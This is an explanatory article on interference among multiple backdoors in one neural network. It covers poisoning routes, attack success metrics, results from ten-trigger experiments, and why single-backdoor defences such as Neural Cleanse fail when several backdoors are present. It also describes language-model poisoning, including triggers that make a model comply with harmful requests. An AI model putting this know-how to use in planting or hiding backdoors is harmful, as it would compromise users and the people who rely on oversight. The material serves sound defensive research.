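# Interference between multiple backdoors in one model

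## What a backdoor is and how one model comes to hold several

A backdoor is a rule that a neural network learns in training. It makes the network produce an output chosen by an attacker (the target) whenever a certain pattern (the trigger) appears in the input, and leaves the network's behaviour unchanged otherwise. Some authors call this a "trojan". When one network holds several backdoors, some work as well as they would alone, some stop working, and sometimes the trigger of one produces the target of another. Most research has dealt with one backdoor at a time, so work on several in one network is newer and its results are less consistent.

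Suppose a classifier sorts small photographs into ten classes, one of which is "airplane". An attacker pastes a tiny checkerboard into the corner of some training photographs of cats, trucks and frogs and relabels them all "airplane". After training, the network still sorts ordinary photographs correctly, but it labels any photograph with the checkerboard an airplane. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) gave an early demonstration with street signs. The network mistook a stop sign for a speed-limit sign when the stop sign had a sticker on it, such as a yellow Post-it note, and its accuracy on signs without a sticker fell by less than 1%.

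In a language model, the trigger is usually a word or phrase and the target is a kind of text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, added documents to the training text that began normally, then contained the trigger, then continued in random tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). The trained models produced gibberish after the trigger and coherent text without it. A second backdoor in the same paper switched the output from English to German. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of a programme run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA, describe a subtler target, in which the model answers the user's question correctly and then drifts into an advertisement for a fictional product. The model wrote advertisements that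 suited the question and were not among its training examples.

### How a network learns a backdoor

A network computes its output in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies them by weights, adds constants and passes every result through a simple nonlinear function. In the notation of Gu and colleagues, layer $i$ computes

$$a_i = \phi(w_i a_{i-1} + b_i),$$

where $a_{i-1}$ is the output of the layer before, $w_i$ holds the weights, $b_i$ the constants and $\phi$ is the nonlinear function. Each entry of $a_i$ is the activation of one neuron. The weights are the part that matters most for this subject, because training sets them and every input passes through the same ones.

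If we treat a layer's activations as coordinates, a layer with 512 neurons places each input at a point in a 512-dimensional space called the feature space. In the later layers of a trained classifier, photographs of the same class lie close together in this space. Ordinary inputs fill only part of it, and triggered inputs often land elsewhere, in what researchers call the out-of-distribution region. *Coward* (2025), a paper on detecting backdoors with planted watermarks, treats a backdoor as a mapping from that region to a target.

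Training uses a loss, a number that is large when the network's outputs are far from the labels in the training data. The gradient is a list of slopes, one per weight, and each slope is how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. A training step moves each weight a small distance against its slope, and many such steps reduce the loss.

The training procedure does not distinguish between the intended task and a planted backdoor. Gu and colleagues describe how an attacker who could choose the network's design could build two parallel networks, one for the intended task and one to detect the trigger, with a final layer that lets the second override the first. But the user normally fixes the design in advance, so the trigger detector has to fit into the same weights as the intended task. A second trigger detector has to fit into those weights too.

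Li, He and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcuts Everywhere and Nowhere*, write the training problem for $m$ backdoors as one clean loss plus one loss per backdoor. In slightly simplified notation:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_c}\big[L(f_\theta(x),\,y)\big] \;+\; \sum_{k=1}^{m} \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_k}\big[L(f_\theta(t_k(x)),\,y_k)\big]$$

$\theta$ stands for all the weights, $f_\theta$ for the network, $L$ for the loss and $\mathbb{E}$ for an average over examples. $D_c$ is the clean data. $D_k$ is the set of examples that carry backdoor $k$, $t_k$ inserts its trigger, and $y_k$ is its target. When $m=1$, this is the ordinary case of a single backdoor.

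All $m+1$ terms share one $\theta$. The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so if a parameter has to rise for one backdoor and fall for another, the two gradients partly cancel and the parameter moves in the direction of the larger one. The formula gives every term equal weight, whereas ordinary training on the pooled data counts every example equally, so a backdoor with 1% of the examples enters the total with a weight of 0.01. A backdoor with few examples can therefore be outweighed by another even when its own loss is high.

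### Attack success rate, clean accuracy and poisoning rate

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs for which the model outputs the backdoor's target. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without a trigger, and a backdoor that lowers it is easy to notice. An ASR needs a baseline. A network that guesses at random among ten classes will output any given target 10% of the time, so an ASR of 12% on such a task amounts to no backdoor.

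Papers differ in how they use attack success rate (ASR). Souly and colleagues computed it for a backdoor that switched the model's output into German and for another, planted during fine-tuning, that made the model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. For a backdoor that turned the output to gibberish, they measured how much less predictable the text became after the trigger. They also counted how often the model correctly ignored phrases that resembled the trigger. This last measure matters more when a model holds several backdoors, because a backdoor that responds to phrases similar to its own trigger may also respond to another backdoor's trigger.

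The poisoning rate is the share of the training data that carries a trigger and its target. With several backdoors, it can mean either the total rate or the rate for each backdoor. Li and colleagues mostly used a total rate of 10% divided among ten triggers, or 1% per backdoor. On their main dataset, CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, that is 500 images per backdoor. Their lowest total rate, 0.2%, left ten images per backdoor. In this setup, "a poisoning rate of 1%" could therefore mean 500 images per backdoor if it refers to each backdoor, or 50 if it refers to the total.

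Even a clearly labelled rate can mislead when models differ in size. Souly and colleagues trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, giving the larger ones proportionally more text. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to implant a backdoor, while 100 were not. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The number of poisoned examples is therefore the better guide, at least for a single backdoor. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the number needed per backdoor stays constant when several are present.

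### How several backdoors meet in one model

Public data is the route most open to attackers. Developers train on text and images that are scraped from the web or crowdsourced, and the US standards institute NIST (2025) notes that an adversary with limited money could control a fraction of the public datasets in use. Several adversaries could do this without knowing about one another. *Backdoors Stuck At The Frontdoor* (Datta and Shadbolt, 2022) models this as a game in which each attacker contributes a private dataset to a common pool, chooses a trigger and a target, and receives a payoff equal to its ASR on the model that a defender trains on the pool. Li and colleagues assume that such attackers poison different examples, which is reasonable at low poisoning rates because attackers acting independently will seldom pick the same photograph out of 50,000.

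A single attacker may also want more than one backdoor. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) gives redundancy and a wider attack surface as the motives, and its experiments put two to four backdoors into one model together. Of these 37 backdoors, 30 passed the paper's test for a working backdoor, which includes an attack success rate (ASR) of at least 95%. In the IARPA programme, Reese and colleagues placed up to four triggers in one image classifier, each with its own source and target class. They treat four as a practical choice rather than a hard limit, since each additional trigger increases the risk of misclassifications unrelated to the triggers.

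*Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (2026) reports a steeper decline for an unusual kind of backdoor, in which the model's answer to a chosen input depends on the hardware that runs it. ASR stayed above 50% for up to four chosen inputs, and the attack was ineffective beyond that. The proposed explanation is that each input must lie close to a boundary between two answers, which is possible for only a limited number of unrelated inputs with one set of weights if the model is to remain useful.

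Federated learning brings in several parties by design. Many clients train copies of a model on data that they keep to themselves, and a server averages their updates. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Cooperative Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, write one round as follows. The server sends out the global model $G^t$. Client $i$ takes training steps on its own data and returns a local model $W_i^{t+1}$. The server then computes

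$$G^{t+1} = G^t + \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(W_i^{t+1} - G^t\big),$$

where $n$ is the number of clients in the round and $\eta$ a step size. A client that trains on triggered examples contributes a backdoor through its term in the sum. Nguyen and colleagues picture competing companies that jointly train a recommendation system, one of which wants it to favour its own products. Their experiments had up to eight such clients, each with its own trigger and target. This setting differs from the scraped dataset in one respect that bears on interference: the backdoors meet as finished weight changes, which the server adds together, and not as examples in a common pool.

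A model can also pass through several developers. Each may download a trained model, fine-tune it (train it further on a smaller dataset for a new purpose) and perhaps publish the result, and someone can add a backdoor at each stage. The model ends up with several backdoors only if the early ones survive the later training, which they can. Gu and colleagues retrained their American street-sign network on Swedish signs, and its accuracy still fell by 25% on average when the old trigger was present. The network still responded to the trigger but no longer had the original target, because the Swedish network used different classes.

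Model merging is a newer variant of the same trade, in which a developer combines the weights of separately fine-tuned models into one. *From Parameters to Feature Space* (2026) describes a merged model for six tasks with two compromised components, which represent third-party models from independent adversaries. Without the paper's defence, the merged model's average attack success rate (ASR) was about 80%.

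The owner of a language model can plant a backdoor in it to help detect stolen copies. The owner fine-tunes the model to give a secret answer to a secret query, and later sends the query to a product suspected of running a stolen copy. If the product gives the secret answer, that is evidence that it runs the owner's model. Researchers call such a backdoor a watermark or a fingerprint. *Inhibitory Attacks on Backdoor-based Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (Fu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) explains that other kinds of fingerprint rely on inherent properties of the model and require access to its internals, which a suspected thief who offers only an online interface will not give. The backdoor methods it surveys differ mainly in their secret queries and answers: one uses an odd instruction, another uses tokens that the model has rarely seen in training, a third derives its pairs by cryptography,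 and a fourth hides the ownership message inside a normal-looking reply.

An owner may plant many such pairs, and a fingerprinted model can pick up an attacker's backdoor or another owner's fingerprint further down the line. In the tests by Fu and colleagues, further fine-tuning on a general instruction dataset erased none of the fingerprints. (Their "attack success rate" is the share of fingerprint answers that an attack suppresses, the reverse of the usual meaning.)

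By these routes, a model can acquire its backdoors in parallel or in sequence. In parallel planting, it learns them all in the same training run, as with a poisoned web scrape. In sequential planting, it already has one backdoor when the next is added, as with successive fine-tuning. Federated learning allows both, depending on whether the malicious clients take part in the same rounds. In the formal sequential set-up of Li and colleagues, the earlier poisoned examples stay in the dataset while the later backdoor is added, so the model keeps training on the first. Someone else who fine-tunes a downloaded model doesn't have those examples, so the first backdoor has to survive without further training on them, which is a harder test.

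### Several backdoors, or one trigger in several parts

The phrase "multi-trigger attack" can refer to several backdoors or to one backdoor with a composite trigger. Li and colleagues include an attack of the second kind, a "hybrid" that blends four known trigger patterns into every poisoned image and has one target for the blend. A related attack in federated learning, which Nguyen and colleagues contrast with their own, splits a single trigger into pieces with a common target and gives one piece to each of several cooperating clients.

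The number of backdoors in a model depends on how many trigger-target rules the training data teach, not on how many patterns appear in the image. Reese and colleagues describe an arrangement in which a red polygon turns class 2 into class 3 and a blue polygon turns class 2 into class 4. Even if the polygons have the same shape, there are two rules and so two backdoors. In Li and colleagues' hybrid, the model never had to learn what a single component should do. The full blend reached an ASR of at least 90%, while one of its components, presented alone, ended training at 53% and another at 21%. The lower figures measure how well part of a trigger substitutes for the whole, not how much other backdoors have weakened it.

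### Why backdoors that work alone may fail together

Published results on separate backdoors differ widely. *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025) planted three triggers in parallel in language models, and each trigger's ASR stayed within about two percentage points of what it achieved alone. Datta and Shadbolt found nearly the opposite on CIFAR-10. A single attacker reached an ASR of 89.8%, but with a hundred attackers the average was 12.1%, close to the 10% of random guessing, although the model's accuracy on the defender's validation data did not change. *Widen The Backdoor To Let More Attackers In* (2021) had earlier called this the "backfiring effect" and built two defences on it.

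Part of that collapse comes from a scarcity of examples. In Datta and Shadbolt's design, the attackers divide a fixed portion of the data among them, so each of the hundred supplied a hundredth of the examples that the lone attacker had. This loss is dilution rather than interference. But scarcity can't explain everything. *Coward* reports an experiment in which the first backdoor was fully trained before a second party planted another with a different target. The first one's ASR fell steadily as the second went in, and clearly by more than under ordinary fine-tuning.

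## What counts as interference and how to measure it

When a model has several backdoors, one of them can have a low attack success rate (ASR) for different reasons, which the ASR alone can't distinguish. The other backdoors may have weakened it, it may have had too few training examples, or later training may have weakened it. The model may also respond to its trigger but produce another backdoor's target.

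### Four effects that look alike

Let $A_k(n)$ be the ASR of backdoor $k$ when it is alone in the model and has $n$ poisoned training examples. Let $A_k(n \mid S)$ be its ASR with the same $n$ examples when the model also holds a set $S$ of other backdoors. Interference is the difference:

$$I_k = A_k(n \mid S) - A_k(n)$$

It is negative when the others do harm and positive when they help, which also happens.

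Dilution involves no other backdoor's behaviour, only the loss of examples. If $m$ backdoors share a budget of $N$ examples equally, dilution is $A_k(N/m) - A_k(N)$. An experiment that compares a lone backdoor on the full budget with the same backdoor in a group on a shared budget measures the sum of the two effects:

$$A_k(N/m \mid S) - A_k(N) = \underbrace{A_k(N/m) - A_k(N)}_{\text{dilution}} + \underbrace{A_k(N/m \mid S) - A_k(N/m)}_{\text{interference}}$$

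Suppose a backdoor trained alone reaches an attack success rate (ASR) of 95% with 500 poisoned images and 80% with 50. When ten backdoors share 500 images, with 50 each, its ASR is 65%. The drop from 95% to 80% is dilution, and the further drop from 80% to 65% is interference. Comparing only the 95% and the 65% would wrongly attribute the full 30-point loss to interference. The backfiring effect in *Widen The Backdoor To Let More Attackers In* needs to be separated into dilution and interference in the same way.

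When backdoors are planted one after another, overwriting is the part of an earlier backdoor's weakening that a later backdoor caused. Networks tend to forget some of what they have learned whenever training moves on to other data, so a simple before-and-after comparison counts ordinary forgetting as overwriting. The fair comparison is with a copy of the model that had the same amount of further training but no second backdoor.

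Cross-activation can be measured with $C_{jk}$, the share of inputs with trigger $j$ that receive the target of backdoor $k$. The entries with $j = k$ are the ordinary ASRs, and a high value anywhere else is cross-activation, provided the two targets differ. For example, a patch meant to turn photographs into "airplane" might turn 92% of them into "ship", the target of another backdoor. Its ASR would be close to zero, as if the later backdoor had erased it, even though the network responds strongly to the patch. When the two targets are the same, cross-activation can look like two working backdoors, because the network may give the right target by responding to the patch as if it were the other trigger, without ever having learned a separate rule for the patch.

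### The controls

The first control is to train a model on each backdoor alone, with the same number of poisoned examples as that backdoor has in the group. Clean originals should replace the other backdoors' poisoned images, so that the training set stays the same size. For sequential planting, the control is further training without a second backdoor, which the *Coward* experiment included.

Testing every trigger against every target reveals cross-activation when the backdoors have different targets. If they share a target, the experimenter has to train a model on all but one of the backdoors and test the omitted trigger. If that trigger still produces the shared target, its score in the full model is little evidence that the model learned that backdoor separately.

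The score also depends on which test images are used. *Protecting Against Simultaneous Data Poisoning Attacks* (Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) leaves out images that already belong to the target class. If a balanced ten-class test set included them, a trigger with no effect would score about 10%, because a tenth of the images belong to that class. Without them, the score for such a trigger falls to the rate at which the network misclassifies other images as the target class, which is about 0.5% for a classifier with 95% clean accuracy and evenly spread errors.

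Results should give the ASR of each backdoor, since an average of 33% can mean that all the backdoors are weak or that some work and the rest fail. Each condition also needs several training runs. Small triggers in particular can succeed in one run and fail in the next, and without repeated runs this variation looks like interference.

### What the correct label shows

When a triggered image misses its target, the label it gets instead indicates how the backdoor failed. If a picture of a frog with the trigger is still classified as "frog", the trigger has no effect, because the network never learned the backdoor or has since lost it. If the picture is classified as neither "frog" nor the target, the failure is confusion, meaning that the trigger does affect the network but the network has not reliably linked it to the right output.

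The share of triggered inputs that the model classifies correctly is usually called robust accuracy. *BackdoorBench* (2024), which pairs 12 attacks with 16 defences, reports it as R-Acc next to clean accuracy and ASR. The invented figures below show what R-Acc adds to those two metrics for a trigger that targets "airplane" in a model whose second backdoor targets "ship".

| Airplane | Ship | Correct label | Other | Reading |
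|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1% | 3% | 1% | The backdoor works |
| 1% | 1% | 94% | 4% | Not learned, or lost |
| 2% | 92% | 5% | 1% | Cross-activation |
| 48% | 46% | 5% | 1% | The network confuses the two triggers |
| 15% | 12% | 25% | 48% | General confusion |

The second and third rows have almost the same ASR but opposite causes. A heavy trigger, such as a colour filter over the whole image, can make a frog hard to recognise even for a network without a backdoor, so the experimenter should also measure a clean network's accuracy on the triggered images.

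### Ten triggers in one classifier

Li and colleagues ran more than 200 experiments on how ten different triggers behave together. OnePixel alters a single pixel. BadNets is a small checkerboard, and Adv is an adversarially perturbed version of it. Trojan and Dynamic are optimised patterns, and Dynamic changes from image to image. Blend lays a faint picture over the whole image, SIG adds sinusoidal stripes, Smooth adds a pattern without sharp edges, Nash applies a colour filter, and WaNet slightly warps the image.

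The three labelling schemes differ in how much the backdoors' target labels agree. In All2One, every trigger has the same target. In All2All, every trigger makes the model predict the class after the image's true one, so a class 3 image is classified as class 4. In All2Random, the targets are random. ASR can be close to 100% in All2Random only if each trigger keeps one random target for all images, because no network could predict a label drawn anew each time.

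For parallel planting on CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues trained two convolutional networks (ResNet-18 and MobileNet-V2) from scratch and fine-tuned two pre-trained vision transformers (ViT-Small and ViT-Base). The total poisoning rate was 10%, 1%, 0.5% or 0.2%, which gave each trigger 500, 50, 25 or 10 images. The table shows the ASR (%) averaged over the four networks for some of these conditions.

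| Trigger | All2One, 500 images | All2One, 50 | All2One, 10 | All2All, 500 | All2All, 50 | All2Random, 500 | All2Random, 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OnePixel | 94.0 | 75.2 | 10.6 | 83.3 | 38.1 | 88.7 | 66.5 |
| BadNets | 100.0 | 100.0 | 42.8 | 93.8 | 65.5 | 51.6 | 52.8 |
| Trojan | 99.7 | 91.3 | 33.9 | 93.2 | 59.4 | 99.7 | 83.7 |
| Blend | 99.6 | 95.6 | 52.4 | 82.8 | 29.7 | 99.7 | 88.5 |
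| SIG | 99.6 | 91.9 | 50.0 | 87.9 | 28.4 | 99.5 | 89.1 |
| Adv | 99.8 | 99.3 | 38.4 | 92.8 | 64.4 | 41.8 | 38.9 |
| Smooth | 95.9 | 57.2 | 1.8 | 83.8 | 12.0 | 90.1 | 38.2 |
| Nash | 98.1 | 46.1 | 2.4 | 86.8 | 11.2 | 96.4 | 53.4 |
| Dynamic | 100.0 | 99.1 | 90.3 | 90.7 | 57.3 | 99.7 | 97.1 |
| WaNet | 98.0 | 73.1 | 5.4 | 84.7 | 17.5 | 96.8 | 48.6 |
| Mean | 98.5 | 82.9 | 33.3 | 88.0 | 38.4 | 86.4 | 65.7 |

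Average clean accuracy stayed between 95.1% and 96.2% in every condition, so it gives no hint of which backdoors worked.

Having too few poisoned images is the obvious explanation for most of the failures, since all ten triggers were present at every poisoning rate and only the number of images changed. With 10 images each and a common target, Dynamic still reached 90%, while Smooth and Nash barely rose above the level of an ignored trigger. Li and colleagues also attribute the failures at the lowest rates to differences in trigger strength, not to overwriting. But the study has no lone-trigger runs with 50, 25 or 10 images. Smooth might have reached 2% or 40% by itself with 10 images, so these data can't show how much the other nine triggers weakened it.

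The study compares lone triggers with the group at the 10% rate on ResNet-18. The average ASR was 97.96% alone and 97.95% together. The comparison doesn't match the number of examples, since each lone trigger apparently had the full 10%, or 5,000 images, against 500 in the group. This mismatch makes the result stronger, because a tenfold cut in data and the addition of nine other triggers caused almost no loss in average ASR. But this was also the easiest test available. The group's figures match those for the common target, and ASRs this close to 100% left little room to see an effect from either the smaller data share or the other triggers.

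ASR fell furthest under the next-class scheme, from 88.0% with 500 images to 3.0% with 10. Li and colleagues suspect that the rotating labels disrupt the link between trigger and target. A simpler explanation is that the network has to learn ten mappings for each trigger, one per source class, and 10 images provide only about one example of each. This scheme also has a lower ceiling, because a network can only output the next class if it has recognised the original one, so ASR can't rise much above clean accuracy. BadNets reached 92.8% on MobileNet-V2, where clean accuracy was 93.0%, and 98.2% on ViT-Small, where it was 98.3%. The lower ASR on smaller networks is therefore partly due to their weaker classification.

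Dilution cannot explain the low results for BadNets and Adv under random targets. With 500 images each, they reached 52% and 42%, although the same images gave about 100% with a common target. Cutting BadNets to 50 images made no difference. Without these two triggers, the gap between the common target and random targets at 500 images shrinks from 12 points to about 2. Li and colleagues suggest that other triggers easily influence fixed patterns, but OnePixel and Trojan are also fixed patterns and reached 89% and nearly 100%.

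Adv is a modified BadNets, and their two ASRs add up to between 91% and 96% on each of the four networks. This would be expected if the network could not distinguish the two patterns and divided the images between their targets, as in the fourth row of the invented table. A table of triggers against targets would show whether this happened, but the study has none for parallel planting. Li and colleagues also planted BadNets with Trojan, Blend, SIG and Nash, but without Adv, on a 20-class subset of ImageNet. At the 10% rate with random targets, BadNets reached 84% on ResNet-50 and 99% on ViT-Base. This supports the explanation but does not prove it, because the dataset and the number of triggers also changed.

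The ImageNet results also show why averages mislead. With a common target and a 10% total rate, the five triggers had an average ASR of 80%, but four were between 85% and 96% and Trojan was at 31%. Trojan did about as badly with the other two labelling schemes. It may be a poor trigger for larger images, or the other four may have interfered with it. A run with Trojan alone would be needed to tell which.

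### Planting in sequence and blending

In the sequential experiment, Li and colleagues added a new trigger to ResNet-18 every ten epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training data). OnePixel's attack success rate started at 91.9%, then fell to 41.0% after BadNets was added and to 2.5% after Trojan. The paper calls this overwriting. The experiment had no control for further training without new triggers, but ordinary forgetting is an unlikely cause because the earlier poisoned images are supposed to stay in the training data. If they did, the result is hard to reconcile with the parallel experiment, in which the same network was trained on ten triggers at once and OnePixel reached 94.5%. Either the order of learning matters a great deal or ten epochs were too few for the network to settle.

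The evidence for cross-activation in this experiment is less clear. Li and colleagues report that Trojan, Blend and Dynamic each activate the BadNets backdoor at 100%, and Smooth at 45%, and that BadNets itself recovered from 45% to 100% when Dynamic was added. These seem to be the same numbers described in two ways. If they are the ASR of the BadNets trigger after each successive planting, then 100% after Trojan means that BadNets survived, not that one trigger produces another's target. The recovery is also ambiguous, because the old rule may have come back or the network may have begun to treat the checkerboard as the new Dynamic trigger. With a common target, the outputs would be identical in both cases.

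The results for the hybrid trigger depended on when they were measured. Nash, one of its components, reached 97% before epoch 20 but ended at 53%. The hybrid trigger also temporarily activated Blend and SIG, which were not among its components, but it no longer did so by the end of training. A measurement at epoch 20 would have recorded cross-activation that the finished model did not have.

### Several backdoors at full strength

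Alex and colleagues gave each backdoor the same poisoning rate in group runs as in its lone run, so any difference between the runs is due to interference or chance. Several backdoors together lowered clean accuracy by less than 1% on CIFAR-10, GTSRB (German street signs, 43 classes) and Imagenette (a ten-class ImageNet subset with about 9,500 training images). On the full ImageNet, with 1,000 classes and a total poisoning rate of 0.28%, the backdoors reached an average attack success rate (ASR) of 88.6%.

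The percentages below come from *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* (Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2024), the earlier version of the paper, in which every backdoor had a different target. The stripes resemble SIG, but the poisoned images come from the target class and keep their labels. Narcissus is an optimised trigger that needs only 25 images.

| Trigger | CIFAR-10, alone | CIFAR-10, together | GTSRB, alone | GTSRB, together |
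|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corner patch | 92.9 | 91.6 | 90.4 | 93.2 |
| Single pixel | 67.1 | 35.0 | 1.0 | 93.1 |
| Random-noise blend | 100.0 | 99.3 | 98.5 | 99.7 |
| Dimple-pattern blend | 99.9 | 96.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Sinusoidal stripes | 18.9 | 45.4 | 57.0 | 49.4 |
| Narcissus | 75.6 | 99.9 | – | – |
| Frequency pattern | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.7 | 100.0 |
| Mean | 79.2 | 81.1 | 74.4 | 89.2 |

On CIFAR-10 the mean moved by two points, while the single-pixel backdoor lost 32 and the Narcissus and stripes backdoors gained about 25 each. Some of these changes are probably noise. The model with only the Narcissus backdoor had an unusually low clean accuracy of 87.6%, which suggests a poor training run. When Alex and colleagues retrained it with defences that failed to stop the backdoor, its ASR was between 82% and 91%. In similar retrainings of the model with only the stripes backdoor, the ASR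 was between 23% and 41%, well above the original 18.9%. The defences discard some of the data, so these retrainings are imperfect repeats, but they make both gains look smaller. The single-pixel backdoor's loss is also doubtful, because its ASR reached 71% in one defended run with the other backdoors present.

On GTSRB, the single pixel's gain is much too large and consistent for that. Across six defences, its attack success rate stayed between 0.5% and 2.4% alone and between 91% and 94% in the group. Alex and colleagues suggest that the patch, which sits in the same corner, taught the network to attend to that corner. The same two triggers showed no such benefit on CIFAR-10. One possible reason is that the CIFAR-10 training randomly cropped and flipped the images, which moves a corner trigger around, and the GTSRB training did not, but nobody has tested this.

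### Why defences built for one backdoor fail against several

Many defences look for outliers, and a backdoor stands out less when the model contains others. Neural Cleanse is the clearest example. For each class, it searches for the smallest change that turns any image into that class, then flags classes for which this change is far smaller than the median. If an attacker has targeted enough classes, the median is also small and none of them stands out. Alex and colleagues say they verified this experimentally. On GTSRB, Neural Cleanse reduced the average ASR from 74.4% to 9.7% when each backdoor was present alone. With all six present, it left the ASR unchanged at 89.24%.

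The detection tests by Li and colleagues fit this account. Four detectors did well against ten triggers with a common target, but their scores dropped by nearly 50% under the next-class scheme and 40% under random targets. The number of triggers was the same throughout, so the drop seems to be due to the number of target classes.

Anti-Backdoor Learning has a different weakness. It removes a fixed quota of the examples with the lowest loss early in training, on the theory that networks learn backdoors faster than ordinary images. The backdoor learned fastest can fill that quota and leave the others untouched. The CIFAR-10 results are consistent with this. The defence cut Narcissus to 5% and the frequency pattern to 15%, but the patch and both blends stayed above 93%.

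The proposed explanation for Activation Clustering is less convincing. This method checks whether the activations of a class fall into two groups, clean and poisoned, and Alex and colleagues argue that several backdoors aimed at one class would produce more than two. But in the earlier version, each backdoor had a different target, so each attacked class should have had two groups, as in the runs with a single backdoor. The defence still failed. It cut the frequency backdoor on CIFAR-10 to 0.6% when that backdoor was alone, but left it at 99.8% when the others were present. Something else must have changed in the activations, and Alex and colleagues don't identify it. Apart from the Neural Cleanse result, their explanations are arguments about why each method should fail.

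The paper's own defence, BaDLoss, drops the assumption that networks learn backdoors faster than clean images. The network learned some of the seven more slowly, and it learned Narcissus more slowly until about epoch 10 and faster afterwards. BaDLoss records the loss of every training example over the first part of training, compares each curve with those of 250 images known to be clean, discards the 40% of examples that differ most, and retrains. This cut the average ASR in the group to 8.0% on CIFAR-10 and 10.3% on GTSRB. Discarding the data lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about three points, and the frequency backdoor on GTSRB still had an ASR of 49%. Training on several backdoors at once also made the loss jump abruptly in some epochs, and Alex and colleagues had to filter out these jumps before comparing the curves. The jumps eventually settled, so backdoors that coexist in the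 finished model may still have disturbed one another during training.

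## How similar triggers affect each other

In the ten-trigger experiment by Li and colleagues, BadNets and its altered copy Adv may have performed poorly under random targets because the network could not distinguish between them. For most pairs of triggers, similarity is harder to judge by eye, because two triggers can look completely different and still change a network's activations in nearly the same way.

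### Similarity in the input, in word embeddings and in the features

Similarity in the raw input is visible to a person. Two image triggers are similar in this sense if they change the same pixels in the same way, and two text triggers are similar if they share words or letters.

Word embeddings give a different measure of similarity. A language model first replaces each token with a list of numbers, its embedding, which it learned in training. Tokens that people use in similar ways tend to have similar embeddings, so "James" and "Jim" can be close even though their spelling differs. The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, treated as vectors. It is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

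The later layers then turn the embeddings, or the pixels of an image, into features. To compare triggers at this stage, researchers measure how far and in which direction each trigger moves the activations. Let $h(x)$ be the activations of a layer for input $x$, and let $D$ be a set of inputs. The average shift caused by trigger $t$, and the similarity of two triggers, are

$$\Delta_t = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\big[h(x \text{ with } t)-h(x)\big], \qquad s(t_1,t_2)=\frac{\Delta_{t_1}\cdot\Delta_{t_2}}{\|\Delta_{t_1}\|\,\|\Delta_{t_2}\|}.$$

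The subtraction matters. Without it, two triggered copies of the same sentence would look similar simply because the sentence is the same.

In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for pairs of backdoors in language models. The backdoors all had the same target, complying with harmful requests that the model would otherwise refuse. The triggers were odd strings ("BadMagic" and a long run of random letters), writing styles (the Bible and Shakespeare) and sentence structures. From the middle layers onward, two triggers of the same type had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 1.0. Triggers of different types, such as an odd string and a writing style, still had a similarity of 0.6 to 0.8, although they look nothing alike. The similarity varied more in the early layers.

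Part of this similarity may come from the replies rather than the triggers, as Iwahana and colleagues acknowledge. The measurement used the last token of the prompt, where the model is about to start its reply, and both triggers lead to the same kind of reply. The features are still the best place to look for interference, because the network computes its output from them. Two triggers with similar spelling or embeddings should interfere with each other only if the later layers also represent them similarly.

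### A linear example with two triggers

A small calculation shows why similarity between triggers can help or harm. Suppose the features $x$ are fixed and the network computes one score from them, $w\cdot x$, where $w$ holds the weights. A positive score means "airplane" and a negative score means "ship". One trigger adds the vector $t_1$ to the features, and the other adds $t_2$. Both vectors have length 1, and the cosine of the angle between them is $r$.

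If the targets are opposed, the weights have to satisfy $w\cdot t_1=1$ and $w\cdot t_2=-1$. Any part of $w$ that lies outside the plane of $t_1$ and $t_2$ makes it longer without changing either score, so the shortest solution combines only these two vectors. By symmetry it has the form $w=a(t_1-t_2)$. Then $w\cdot t_1=a(1-r)$, which gives $a=1/(1-r)$ and

$$\|w\|^2=a^2\|t_1-t_2\|^2=\frac{2-2r}{(1-r)^2}=\frac{2}{1-r}.$$

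If the targets are the same, both scores have to be 1. The shortest solution is $w=(t_1+t_2)/(1+r)$, and its squared length is $2/(1+r)$.

| Cosine $r$ | Opposed targets | Same target |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.33 | 4 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 1.33 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 1.05 |
| 0.99 | 200 | 1.01 |

A single trigger needs a squared length of 1. At $r=0.9$, adding a second trigger with the same target increases this by about 5%, while adding one with the opposed target multiplies it by 20. Whether the targets agree makes no difference if the triggers are unrelated, and opposed targets are impossible if the triggers are identical.

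Long weight vectors are a problem because they also amplify the rest of the input. For opposed targets at $r=0.9$, $w$ has a length of about 4.5 and points along the difference between the two triggers. If an ordinary photograph's features vary by 0.1 in that direction, its score changes by 0.45, nearly half the effect of a trigger. Training may also stop before the weights are long enough. A squared length of 2 is enough for unrelated triggers, but at $r=0.9$ it gives opposed scores of only about 0.32 and −0.32.

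The example also shows cross-activation. Suppose the network has learned only the first trigger, so $w=t_1$. The second trigger then gets a score of $r$, so at $r=0.9$ it has 90% of the first trigger's effect even though no one has planted it.

This illustration does not model deep networks. A deep network learns its features as well as its final weights, so training can move two triggers apart in feature space and lower $r$. The example is closest to cases where the features stay fixed while the backdoors are added.

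### Alternative triggers

In the linear example, any pattern that moves the features in the right direction activates the backdoor, whether or not it appeared in training. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (Abad, Franch and colleagues, 2026) argues that the same is true of trained image classifiers, and calls such patterns alternative triggers.

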